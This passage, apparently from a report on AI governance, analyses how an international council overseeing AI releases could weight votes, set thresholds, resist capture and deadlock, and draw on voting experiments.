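The more serious problem is the assumption that citizens vote as if they were tossing separate coins. If each of a million voters has a 51% chance of saying yes, the expected lead is 20,000 votes, and a tie is practically impossible. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. They found that the chance of one vote being decisive among *n* voters is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, not 1/√*n*, because large electorates have fewer close results than coin tosses would produce. On that evidence, weights proportional to population are "basically fair", so a delegate who represents a hundred times as many people should have about a hundred times as many votes.

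Other researchers argue that the best weights depend on how alike people within each country think. According to *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016), welfare is highest with square-root weights if citizens' preferences are independent, and with proportional weights if everyone in a country wants the same thing. Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, study the cases in between with models that physicists use for interacting particles. They judge a council by the average gap between its vote and the public's. People in one country share news media, a government and perhaps a large AI industry, so their views on a release are unlikely to be independent. Square-root weights would then give large countries too little power, at least by Penrose's standard of equal power for citizens.

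### Other grounds for weighting

Weighting votes by population counts each person equally, but governments cast the votes. China and India had 37% of the world's people in 2005, and each country's delegates would vote as a single block whether or not its citizens agreed.

Giving every member the same vote favours small countries. Tuvalu, with 12,000 people, would count for as much as China. Gelman and colleagues point out that large populations are already underrepresented in bodies that work this way, such as the United Nations General Assembly and the US Senate. The case for equal votes is strongest when members are independent and have to consent to the arrangement, since a small country has little reason to join a council where it will never have any influence.

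An oversight body can also allocate votes by financial contribution, as the International Monetary Fund largely does. This encourages members to contribute, and contributors usually expect a say in how the body is run. But it favours rich countries and investors, who may not be the people an accident would harm most.

Weighting votes by exposure to harm would give more votes to the people most at risk. It works best when the harm falls on an identifiable group, such as the workers in one trade. If a model endangers everyone equally, the weights are the same as they would be by population. Exposure is also hard to measure, because every member gains by exaggerating its own and the developer often has the best evidence about how dangerous the model is. Patients waiting for a cure could reasonably claim votes too, because delay exposes them to harm.

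Expertise is a good reason to give a member extra votes, but only on questions of fact. Suppose one member is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, with independent errors. The expert's odds of being right are 9 to 1, and each of the others' are 3 to 2. If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, we can multiply the odds of members who agree, which gives about 7.6 to 1 for five ordinary members and 11.4 to 1 for six. The expert should therefore outvote five of them but not six. A problem with giving experts more votes is that many of the people who know a model best work for its developer.

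A council that can't agree on one basis for counting votes may use two and require a majority on both, known as a double majority. Suppose one of five countries has 60% of the population and the other four have 10% each. The large country decides everything if votes are weighted by population, while any three small ones, with 30% of the people, can outvote the rest if each country has one vote. Under a double majority, a proposal needs the large country and any two small ones. Neither side can pass a proposal without the other, but the large country or any three small ones can block it. If each country voted by coin toss, a proposal would pass half of the time under either count alone and about a third of the time under both together.

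### Seats for groups

Weights matter only for those who have a seat. Suppose 100 participants, perhaps from unions, companies and charities, elect a council of five. Under bloc voting, each participant votes for five candidates and the top five win. A majority of 60 can fill every seat by backing the same five candidates, because each of them gets 60 votes and nobody else can get more than 40.

If 100 participants fill five seats, proportional representation would give a united group of 20 one seat. One simple method is to let each participant vote for only one candidate. If the 20 all choose the same person, that person wins a seat, because the other 80 votes can't put five rivals ahead. But if the 20 split their votes between two candidates, they may get nothing. The single transferable vote, which Ireland uses, reduces this risk by letting voters rank the candidates and transferring votes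 that would otherwise be wasted to their next choices.

In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, Peters describes the general principle as a guarantee to every cohesive group, meaning one whose members want similar things. Nobody has to list the groups beforehand. This would suit an AI council, because the organisers may not know whether nurses and programmers will vote together as workers or separately as users and builders of the technology. If the council meets regularly, a rule that Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 can also make a series of decisions proportional. It gives more influence to the voters whom earlier decisions have satisfied least often. The full guarantee covers only groups that can agree on at least one acceptable option in every round.

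A group can have a fair share of the seats without having a fair share of the power. If the majority of 60 wins three of the five seats and votes together, the two minority members can never change a result under simple majority rule. They can still ask questions, see documents and publish a dissent. If proposals need four votes to pass, the two minority members can block any proposal they both oppose.

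### Votes for shareholders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes to spread influence by spreading ownership. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by the host government, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy shares and vote. Any one country might be limited to 20%. Bostrom says the model is "basically the status quo", or at least the status quo is an imperfect version of it.

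The host government could still stop a release or shut down development of more advanced models. A project would therefore need approval from both the company and the government, which Bostrom calls a "dual veto". Foreign shareholders would have a say in the company's decision but not the government's.

Bostrom argues mainly by comparing his model with a project run by the United States alone, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. For a US project it would be 0.96, even if every American had an equal say. He concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model, but thinks they would have even less under the realistic alternatives. Governments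 and charities could also buy shares on their behalf.

The Gini coefficient is a doubtful measure of control, though, because it ignores thresholds. By Bostrom's figures, the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. If they owned AGI shares in the same proportion, they would nearly have a majority by themselves.

Scattered ownership can also make a large shareholder stronger. Suppose one investor holds 400 of 1,000 shares and 600 people hold one each. The large investor has 40% of the votes but 67% of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index. On the Banzhaf index it has nearly all the power, because 600 people voting independently and at random will almost never split unevenly enough to outvote it. A country that reached the 20% limit, with 800 people holding one share each, would have 25% of the power on the first index and nearly all of it on the second. Which figure is closer to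 the truth depends on whether the small shareholders organise.

Bostrom also suggests that there could be classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. The numbers are only illustrations, and he would like votes to be widely distributed too. But if one of a thousand shares had 1,000 votes and the rest had one each, its owner would have a majority. A limit on how many shares a country may own would not prevent this unless it also applied to votes.

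*Open global investment comparisons and critique* collects the main objections to the plan. One is that investors may not trust the US or Chinese government to respect their property once AGI becomes a matter of national security. Wei Dai objects that the plan would reward founders and early investors for having made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that it might be wrong to punish people financially for following the existing system's incentives, and that higher taxes would be compatible with his model. Others complain that the plan does nothing to bring about a pause, and Bostrom accepts that a pause would fit better in a different proposal. This is a considerable limitation if the council's hardest decision is whether to stop.

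### A 52% share in an international project

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a January 2026 Forethought research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, also proposes tying votes to money, but would give votes only to governments. Several countries would jointly own a project to build AGI, modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat, and would agree to ban frontier training outside it.

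| Owner | Share of equity | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | 15% together | Yes |
| Countries in good standing, which agree not to train frontier models themselves | 10% together | Unclear |
| Outside buyers | 23% together | Countries can, companies can't |

The first two rows cover the nine founding members. Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes, which the United States holds, so it can make them alone. The Banzhaf index therefore gives it all of the power, although the others may hold 48% of the votes.

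Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States can veto these decisions because the others cannot reach two thirds of the votes without it. Whether it needs anyone else's votes depends on how the project counts total votes.

If all of the equity counts, the United States has 52% and needs another 14.7 points to reach two thirds. If companies, which can't vote, buy the whole 23%, only 77 points of equity carry votes, and the US share of those is 52/77, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. The United States would also start with this share if unsold equity didn't count, since MacAskill wants to sell the 23% in stages. It would then need other countries' votes only after voting members had bought more than one point. If countries in good standing can't vote either, the US share rises to 52/67, or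 78%.

In these cases, the only restraint on the United States is the requirement that six of the nine founders agree. It needs the support of five of the other eight, so any four of them can block it. The US share of the power falls from 100% on ordinary decisions to 25% by the Banzhaf index and 44% by the Shapley-Shubik index, though both figures understate the importance of being the only member with a veto. Countries outside the founding nine would have no power, even if they had votes.

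The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the count of founders. Major decisions need two thirds of the "vote share", which is proportional to equity, and companies get no voting rights. The draft doesn't specify whether equity without votes counts toward the total. If it does, the United States needs partners, but if it doesn't and companies hold at least 22 of the 23 points, the United States can make every decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, so this may be an oversight, but a government negotiating from the draft would still need to correct it.

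The list of major decisions matters as much as the threshold. The draft's list includes deployment, the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and limits on the values that developers give it, but not starting or pausing a training run. A scaling policy, which needs two thirds of the vote share, could set conditions for a pause. Without such a condition, the United States would decide by itself. Members also need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. This isn't on the list either, so the United States could grant itself permission and refuse it to others.

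MacAskill defends the 52% mainly on grounds of feasibility, because the United States already dominates AI and he thinks it would refuse to join with less influence. If the project failed, the likely alternative would be American control without any foreign votes. A majority shareholder can also make routine decisions quickly. He argues that a joint project could build enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments, and that partners would demand safeguards against a dictatorship. The other founders have bargaining power because several of them supply essential parts of the chip industry, and he suggests they form a coalition before negotiating.

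How much the United States gives up depends on what the votes are weighted by. These are its shares of the vote among only the nine founders, using 2005 populations.

| Ground for weighting | US share |
|---|---|
| Equal votes | 11% |
| Square root of population | 25% |
| Population | 43% |
| Equity in MacAskill's plan | 78% |

Only the last of these gives it a majority. MacAskill admits that his choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He encourages China to join later, but it would have no place in the founders' count and might prefer to race. He also wants no single country to control superintelligence, yet his plan lets one country make most of the decisions. The founders' count protects outsiders only if at least four of the eight are willing to oppose their most powerful partner.

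Perhaps for this reason, MacAskill doesn't rely on votes alone. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so nobody could use them unless two thirds agreed. If one founder could use the switches without the others' consent, New Zealand would have a stronger veto than its votes could give it. Neither safeguard is in the draft treaty. MacAskill thinks the United States might well reject the switches, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

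## What theory says about deadlock and capture

MacAskill's shutdown switches would protect New Zealand by letting it stop the whole project. Most protections for outvoted members create a similar risk of deadlock, because a member who can block a harmful decision can usually block a useful one too.

### The price of a higher threshold

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock modeled this trade-off in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book. They imagine someone choosing a voting rule before she knows which proposals will come up. She expects two kinds of cost. Exploitation costs, which they call external costs, are the harm she will suffer from decisions that others make against her wishes. They fall as the threshold rises and reach zero at unanimity, because she would never consent to a decision that harms her. Decision costs are the time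 and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of agreements that are never reached, and they rise with the threshold. The best threshold for her minimizes the sum of the two costs.

The effort needed to reach a decision rises most steeply near unanimity. If a council of nine needs five votes and one supporter demands too much for its vote, the others can seek another member's vote instead. If the council needs all nine votes, no member can be replaced, so each can hold out for most of the gain. Buchanan and Tullock explain in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that, for the same reason, getting five votes out of nine is easier than getting a council of five to agree unanimously.

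To put numbers on the trade-off, suppose that each of nine members independently favours a proposal with a probability of 0.6.

| Votes needed | Proposal passes | Proposal fails although a majority favours it | A given member opposes it and it passes | A given member favours it and it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 0% | 24% | 10% |
| 7 | 23% | 50% | 4% | 41% |
| 9 | 1% | 72% | 0% | 59% |

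The third column gives the chance of deadlock, assuming everyone who favours the proposal prefers it to the default outcome. The last two columns approximate the two costs, leaving out the time spent bargaining. A member who minds being overruled as much as losing a proposal she wants does best with a threshold of five. If being overruled is three times as bad for her, seven is best, and if it is ten times as bad, unanimity is best. A council might therefore sensibly require more votes to publish a model's weights, which nobody can take back, than to extend a test by a week.

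These figures assume that members decide independently. If all nine always agreed, a proposal would pass 60% of the time at any threshold. High thresholds cause the most deadlock in councils whose members think differently, which is also where members most want the protection those thresholds give.

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply the same reasoning to states. They blame the unsatisfactory rules of international bodies less on the great powers than on the difficulty of designing a system that both decides efficiently and protects its members. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), they expect similar states to accept lower voting thresholds. That makes sense, because a state loses less when it is outvoted by others that want much the same thing.

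The best voting rule also depends on whether decisions can be enforced. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models countries that cannot be forced to follow a collective decision, and shows that unanimity is the best rule over a wide range of cases. An AI treaty without enforcement might therefore need every government's consent despite the delays, since an outvoted government could keep training AI systems.

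A unanimity rule protects people only if the default outcome is harmless. Buchanan and Tullock say that a person is completely safe only if unanimity applies to "all decisions, public and private". If a developer can release a model without asking anyone, and a council can stop it only by a unanimous vote, the rule protects the developer and leaves everyone else exposed to the model's risks.

### How many seats an interest needs

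Suppose an interest, such as a developer, controls some of the nine seats. If a proposal needs *k* votes, the interest needs *k* seats to force it through and 10 − *k* seats to block it, because blocking must leave only *k* − 1 members to vote in favour. The two numbers always add up to ten.

An interest can also gain a lot from fewer seats than that. The last two columns of the next table show how often a proposal passes when the interest controls two of the nine votes and each of the other seven members favours the proposal with probability 0.6.

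| Votes needed | Seats to force approval | Seats to block | Passes with two captured votes in favour | Passes with two captured votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 42% |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 71% | 16% |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 42% | 3% |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 3% | 0% |

No threshold protects against both dangers. A threshold of five comes closest, because an interest then needs five seats either to force approval or to block it. With a threshold of seven, two captured members can cut the chance of approval from 23% to 3%.

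A stakeholder may be able to block proposals without winning over any council members. If a proposal needs five votes and two seats are empty, it passes 42% of the time, the same as if two members always voted against it. A government that dislikes a council can therefore weaken it by appointing members slowly.

### What the developer must capture

A developer that likes the default outcome only has to block, so the default determines how many seats it needs.

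| Votes needed | Seats the developer needs under "no release without approval" | Seats it needs under "release unless stopped" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

When a bare majority decides, a developer must capture the same number of seats whether the default is to release or to withhold. The default matters more with each extra vote required beyond a bare majority. Raising the threshold to make a council stricter has the opposite effect if the developer can release by default.

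Changing the default also shifts the advantage to members who oppose release. If a model can't be released without seven votes, three members can keep it off the market indefinitely. They might be worried about safety, but they might also work for a competitor. The best argument for putting the burden on the developer is that it usually has the most money at stake and the best information, so it is the most likely to capture seats. This argument is weaker if rivals are equally rich or if delay does serious harm.

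### Veto players

In *Veto Players*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2002) defines a veto player as a person or body, such as a president or a parliament, whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. He argues that big changes become harder as the number of veto players grows, as their views grow further apart, and as the members of each body agree more closely with each other.

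Suppose a developer, its host government and a trade union must all agree to any change in how long a new model waits before release. The developer would like 10 days, the government 30 and the union 90, and each prefers a wait closer to its ideal. If the current wait is 40 days, it can't be changed, because the union rejects anything shorter and the other two reject anything longer. Nor can any other wait between 10 and 90 days be changed.

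Taking away the government's veto wouldn't make change any easier. The government's ideal policy lies between those of the developer and the union, so it wants any change that they both want. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) calls such a player "absorbed". Counting vetoes can therefore mislead, because an additional veto may block every change or none, depending on what its holder wants.

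A default outside the range from 10 to 90 days leaves room for agreement, but it also determines what the agreement looks like.

| Default if nobody agrees | Waits that all three would accept | Outcome if the developer makes a final offer | Outcome if the union makes a final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 0 to 20 days | 10 days | 20 days |
| 120 days | 60 to 120 days | 60 days | 90 days |

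The right to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer is worth 10 days in the first row and 30 in the second. Tsebelis points out that controlling the agenda matters less when the other players would accept very little, and not at all when they would accept nothing. The default matters more than control of the agenda in this example, because even the union's best result under the first default is shorter than the developer's best result under the second.

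Tsebelis argues that people should want the stability that many vetoes bring only if they like the existing policy. He also expects judges and officials to act more independently when politicians can't agree. If an AI council can't agree, the developer's executives are likely to decide instead, unless the default that applies without an agreement prevents them.

### Bargaining in the shadow of the default

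Stakeholders can also pay each other to agree. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict such bargains. Each side's gain from a deal is measured against what it would get if the talks failed, and the two sides settle on the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. Nash proved that this is the only solution with all four of these properties: neither side can do better without the other doing worse, parties in identical positions are treated alike, the outcome doesn't depend on the units in which each side measures its gains, and removing an unchosen option doesn't change the outcome.

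Suppose a release would earn a developer $100 million and do $40 million of expected harm to other people. If the model stays in house by default, the developer can pay those people *p* million dollars for their consent. If they agree on the payment that maximizes the product of their gains, (100 − *p*)(*p* − 40), then *p* is 70 and each side ends up $30 million better off. If the developer may release by default, it pays nothing and the others bear the harm. The model is released in both cases, but the people at risk are compensated only when the default is to keep it in house.

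Now suppose the harm is $150 million. If the default is to keep the model in house, it stays there, because the developer can't afford to compensate everyone. If the default lets the developer release it, the potential victims gain by paying the developer to hold it back, and the price under Nash's solution is $125 million. The decision is again the same under both defaults, but under the second the potential victims pay for it.

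Without such payments, the default stands. A council that holds models by default would block the first release, which does more good than harm, and a council that permits them by default would allow the second, which does more harm than good. Payments can be impossible because the people at risk are too scattered to raise the money, or because nobody can put a price on the harm.

Bargaining also has problems that Nash's solution leaves out. Buchanan and Tullock describe how each party hides what it really wants in order to get a larger share of the gain. They conclude that parties gain less from doing this when they bargain over less at a time. A developer and a council could agree on access for 50 organisations and then for 500, so that neither could hold up the whole release to get better terms. They would have to negotiate every step, though.

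On an international council, governments can offer votes, aid or trade concessions in return for support. Eldar notes in *Vote-Trading in International Institutions* that a side payment can be worth more to the receiver than to the giver, which leaves both better off. But people outside the deal may lose. Who receives the payment also matters. If a release would harm workers, money for retraining compensates them, but a consultancy for their representative on the council may buy the vote and leave the workers with nothing.

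### Money, careers and organised groups

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. In his account, the industry gives politicians votes and resources in return, including campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers. He suspected that many politicians are lawyers because an industry can reward a congressman who is a lawyer by hiring his firm, but would have to bribe one who is a doctor.

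According to Stigler, an industry often wants protection from new rivals more than anything else. A captured council could therefore be very strict, so strictness alone doesn't show that a council is independent. A leading developer might support tests so expensive that only it could afford them, though such tests may still make people safer. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) cites the economist Sam Peltzman's examples of American drug trials and the bank rules of 2010, both of which burden small firms more than large ones.

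Stigler's evidence is weaker than his famous claim. He found that American states in the 1930s set tighter weight limits for lorries where lorries competed more with railways. But in his study of occupational licensing, more than half of the effects were too weak to distinguish from chance. An article in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the paper's faults. Later economists, beginning with Peltzman in 1976, allowed that officials may balance several interests and sometimes decide against business.

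Mancur Olson's theory of collective action explains why decisions so often favour producers. As ProMarket (2021) describes, Stigler took from Olson the idea that small groups organise more easily than large ones. In the example above, the developer would gain $100 million from a release that does $150 million of harm. If the harm falls equally on a million people, each loses $150. The time it takes to read one risk assessment could be worth more than that, and anyone who does campaign shares the benefit with people who don't. The developer keeps all of its gain, so it will spend up to $100 million to secure the release.

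The theory applies less well to groups that are already organised, such as unions and hospitals. It also predicts that a developer will lobby less when other companies would benefit from the same lobbying, because each waits for the others to pay for it.

### Control of information

A regulator can serve the industry by withholding what it knows, even if it never casts a bad vote. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, model a firm, an agency that inspects it and a legislature that depends on the agency's reports. The agency sometimes learns the firm's true costs. It can't forge evidence, but it can hide what it found and claim it found nothing.

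The firm can reward an official's silence with money, future jobs, personal friendship or political help, or by refraining from public criticism. These rewards cost the firm more than they are worth to the official, since bribes can lead to prosecution and most officials would prefer cash to gifts such as dinners. Suppose that hiding a test result is worth $100 million to a developer, and that each dollar of benefit to the evaluator costs the developer two. The developer can then offer up to $50 million of benefit, so the evaluator gains from honesty only if the reward for reporting the result is at least that large. No public body pays such rewards. Laffont and Tirole find that the best response is to reduce what the firm has at stake. A council could do this by approving a release in stages, so that no single test result is worth $100 million, although staging also delays the benefits.

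In their model, an interest group is more powerful when it wants the truth hidden than when it wants the truth known, so the default outcome matters here too. If the developer may release unless the council stops it, an evaluator who reports nothing helps the developer. If the developer needs approval, it needs positive evidence of safety, so the evaluator's silence doesn't help.

Giving the opposing side its own allies in the agency may not restore the balance. Laffont and Tirole show that the distortions from several interest groups can add up instead of cancelling out. If one evaluator hides bad news and another hides good news, the council has less information than if only one of them did so. Laffont and Tirole assume in their model that the legislature is benevolent, which they admit is an oversimplification.

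### Whose views count

A stakeholder can also win before any vote by influencing whose views count and how. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) examines plans to make AI systems follow society's combined values. Such systems hardly exist outside research, but he shows that manipulators could attack them at three points: standing (whose values count), measurement (how designers find out what those values are), and aggregation (how the values are combined). Designers could give standing only to allies, ask loaded questions, or draw group boundaries to suit themselves.

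A council whose members are elected by separate groups has the same weaknesses. Suppose 81 people form nine groups of nine, and each group elects one member by majority vote. Five people in each of five groups can elect five of the nine members, so those 25 people, 31% of the total, can control the council.

Manipulation is hard to prove because several choices may be defensible. One organiser could reasonably give seats only to a model's users, and another could include everyone it might harm. Baum worries that designers will work out which option favours them and then defend it on principle. Asking the public to choose doesn't solve the problem, because someone must first decide who the public is.

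Outsiders can manipulate the process as well, by keeping opponents from voting or by changing what people want. Baum also suggests that if AI systems had standing, people could win by copying the systems that agreed with them. He defines manipulation broadly enough to include education and honest persuasion, which he thinks are good, so a separate ethical standard is needed to decide which kinds of influence a council should prevent.

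### Defences and their costs

Sortition makes it hard to buy members in advance, because nobody knows whom the lottery will pick. How well it protects against capture depends on the decision rule. If one person in ten would always side with the developer, a randomly chosen council of nine has only about a 0.1% chance of including at least five such people, a majority. The chance of at least three, enough to block a proposal that needs seven votes, is about 5%. The chance of at least one is 61%, so sortition works badly with a unanimity rule, which lets any single member block a decision. A council this small would also leave out any given tenth of the population 39% of the time. Its members may know little about AI, which gives power to whoever chooses the experts and writes the briefings.

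Rotating a council's members gives a stakeholder less time to win over each one. But the council loses expertise, and members on short terms need their next job sooner, perhaps from the developer. A council can also rotate power among its current members. *Optimal voting rules for international organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2022) models repeated decisions and finds that the best rule resembles letting members take turns to decide. Taking turns would be dangerous for an irreversible decision, however, because a stakeholder could wait until a friendly member was in charge.

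Conflict-of-interest rules can keep members from voting on their own case or from taking jobs in the industry after they leave. If a proposal needs seven votes out of nine and two members step aside, the other seven must be unanimous, so the threshold should depend on how many can vote. Laffont and Tirole note that bans on later employment have a drawback because expertise is scarce, and they quote the view that conflict-of-interest laws are nearly impossible to enforce except in flagrant cases. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, propose a conditional ban, which would still deter capture without always keeping skilled regulators from a good career.

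Independent funding follows from Stigler's advice to pay regulators for something other than their services to the industry. If a tax on all developers funded evaluators, no company would pay its own evaluator directly, but whoever set the budget could still threaten to cut it.

A second testing team makes it harder to hide results. If each team would conceal a finding that a model is dangerous 20% of the time, and they act independently, both will conceal it only 4% of the time. This figure doesn't hold if the same developer decides what both teams can see, because they are then not independent. The extra team also costs money, gives more people access to a model that may be dangerous, and raises more false alarms. If each team wrongly reports a danger in 5% of cases, at least one will do so in about 10%. In a companion paper subtitled *Regulatory Institutions*, Laffont and Tirole (1988)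 consider public hearings at which advocacy groups can challenge a regulator that has sided with the industry. The hearings help only if those groups have the resources to learn enough to object.

A falling threshold limits deadlock by making a proposal easier to pass over time. Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's project, used one in its early years. According to Forethought's informal overview, important decisions needed the US vote plus another 12.5% of the votes, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which could be met without Europe, so the United States could overcome European opposition by waiting. If a council's threshold similarly fell from seven votes to five after 60 days, a majority of five would have little reason to compromise unless delay would hurt it, and the minority could only postpone the decision until the threshold fell.

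Expiry dates make a council vote again on decisions that may have come from capture or mistakes. If renewal needs seven votes and members form new opinions each time, an approval has a 23% chance of surviving one renewal and a 5% chance of surviving two. A restriction has the same odds if the developer may release the model when it lapses, so an expiry date always strengthens the default, the outcome that applies when a decision lapses. Repeated votes also favour organised groups, which can keep turning up, and make it risky for a hospital to depend on a model that might lose its approval next year.

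Exit rights are another way to protect members who are outvoted. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that weak states join international bodies more readily if they can leave freely. The danger for an AI council is that the country with the leading developers would be the one to leave.

Emergency powers deal with threats that develop faster than a council can meet. In Buchanan and Tullock's model, reaching a decision takes the least time and effort when one person decides, but the expected harm from exploitation is then high. It is higher still if any member may act for the group. Suppose any of nine members can order a pause, and each has a 5% chance of doing so wrongly in a given year. At least one wrongful pause will then occur in 37% of years. If a pause needs two members, the figure falls to 7%. Requiring two members rarely blocks a needed pause, as long as the members notice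 danger independently. If each has an even chance of recognising a real emergency, at least one will do so 99.8% of the time, and at least two will 98% of the time.

A council can also let an emergency pause lapse after two weeks unless five members confirm it. A developer might still lose its lead in two weeks, and an official who can declare one emergency after another can extend the pause indefinitely.

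## Experiments on voting rules and on AI-assisted deliberation

The models of deadlock and capture assume that council members think ahead, guess how others will vote and use whatever power a rule gives them. Researchers can test this assumption by giving several groups the same problem under different rules and comparing what people do.

### Majority and unanimity in laboratory juries

In theory, a unanimity rule can lead members to vote yes despite their own doubts. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested this prediction in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of three or six people had to work out whether the researchers had picked a jar of mostly red balls or one of mostly blue. Each person privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, which had a 70% chance of being that jar's majority color. One jar stood for guilt, and some groups needed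 a majority to "convict" while others needed a unanimous vote.

Game theory makes an exact prediction for groups that must be unanimous to convict. Let *s* be the chance that someone whose ball suggests innocence votes to convict anyway. Each member then votes to convict with probability 0.7 + 0.3*s* if the defendant is guilty and 0.3 + 0.7*s* if not. In a group of *n*, the vote of someone whose ball suggests innocence changes the outcome only when the other *n* − 1 all vote to convict. That person has no reason to prefer either vote if guilt and innocence are equally likely in that case, so 0.3(0.7 + 0.3*s*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.7(0.3 + 0.7*s*)ⁿ⁻¹. Solving for *s* gives 31% in groups of three and 65% in groups of six.

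In the experiment, more than a third of the doubters in groups of three voted to convict, against their own evidence. Nearly half did in groups of six, though the theory predicts a larger share. Such votes were much rarer under majority rule.

For example, suppose a council has six members, each with private evidence about a model, and each member's evidence is right 70% of the time. The model stays in house unless enough members vote to release it.

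| Votes needed | Doubters who vote for release anyway | Unsafe model released | Safe model released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | None | 7% | 74% |
| 6 of 6 | None | 0.1% | 12% |
| 6 of 6 | Half | 8% | 38% |
| 6 of 6 | 65%, as predicted | 19% | 52% |

If members behaved as predicted, unanimity would release more unsafe models than majority rule. But the laboratory groups made fewer wrongful convictions, the equivalent of unsafe releases, under unanimity than under majority rule. One likely reason is that people vote a little erratically, and a single stray "no" blocks a unanimous decision. Stray votes would also block safe models, so a council that adopted unanimity because of this experiment would have to accept more deadlock.

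In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, and let some groups talk before they voted. Without discussion, the three rules led to clearly different decisions, broadly as theory predicts. With discussion, the differences shrank and groups made better decisions under every rule, mainly because participants told each other what they had seen. The table helps explain why the differences shrank. If six members share their evidence honestly and then all vote the way most of it points, the first row applies whether release needs four votes or six.

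Participants in both experiments played for small sums, chose between two fixed options and each had some evidence of their own. A developer with $100 million at stake has more reason to withhold a bad test result than they did, and if it ran the only tests, the other members have no test results to share. Some of Goeree and Yariv's groups had members who wanted different things, but no outsider paid them to vote a certain way.

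### Quadratic voting on a model's behaviour

Inclusive.AI is an online platform where people discuss how an AI model should behave and then vote on changes to it. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) used it to compare quadratic voting, in which *n* votes for an option take *n*² tokens, with weighted voting, in which votes are proportional to tokens. They recruited 114 American users of generative AI and gave them $30 each.

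Participants considered GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. They told a chatbot what they thought of the description, discussed it with each other and had 48 hours to vote on four options. The platform randomly assigned them to four groups. In two groups, everyone had the same number of tokens. In the other two, a fifth of the members held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters.

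| Voting method and token split (participants) | Keep the model | Give more specific facts | Add a user feedback loop | Analyse speakers' emotions | Average rating of the process, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal (29) | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 (30) | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal (27) | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% | 3.96 |
| Weighted, 20/80 (28) | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% | 3.93 |

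The percentages are the average share of tokens participants gave each option. The four options finished in the same order in every group, so on these figures neither the voting method nor the split of tokens changed the decision. This seems to conflict with the claim in the paper's summary that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes". The lead was smallest, at two points, under quadratic voting with unequal tokens, but with 30 people in the group this could easily be chance.

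The averages also count every participant equally, so they don't show how a tally would have come out when a few people held most of the tokens. Each favoured member had about 16 times as many tokens as each of the others, which gave the favoured fifth 80% of the votes under weighted voting. Under quadratic voting, 16 times the tokens buys only four times the votes on a single option. If each participant had put all their tokens on a single option, the favoured fifth would have had half of the votes and needed only one ally for a majority.

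The effects on how people felt about the process were clearer. On a five-point scale, participants' confidence that there would be no unexpected outcome rose by 0.48 points with quadratic voting and by 0.40 with equal tokens. Equal tokens also raised their sense of political equality by 0.81 points. Sharma and colleagues asked about 19 aspects of the process, so one or two effects could look significant by chance, but the effect on political equality is too strong for that to be likely. The group that used quadratic voting with unequal tokens rated the process highest overall, which suggests that people can be content with a process that gives most of them little power.

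Sharma and colleagues also write that quadratic voting gave marginalised voices more influence than one person, one vote would have. No group in the experiment used one person, one vote, so they had no results to compare.

The four options, which the researchers had drawn up from pilot studies, did not include withdrawing the model. Nobody campaigned, bought votes or registered under several names, the behaviours to which quadratic voting is most vulnerable in theory. Some participants doubted that developers would act on the result. OpenAI paid for the work through a 2023 programme that funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the programme, found that its projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and encouraged alternatives that might come from outside the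 technology industry.

### An earlier experiment with ranked voting

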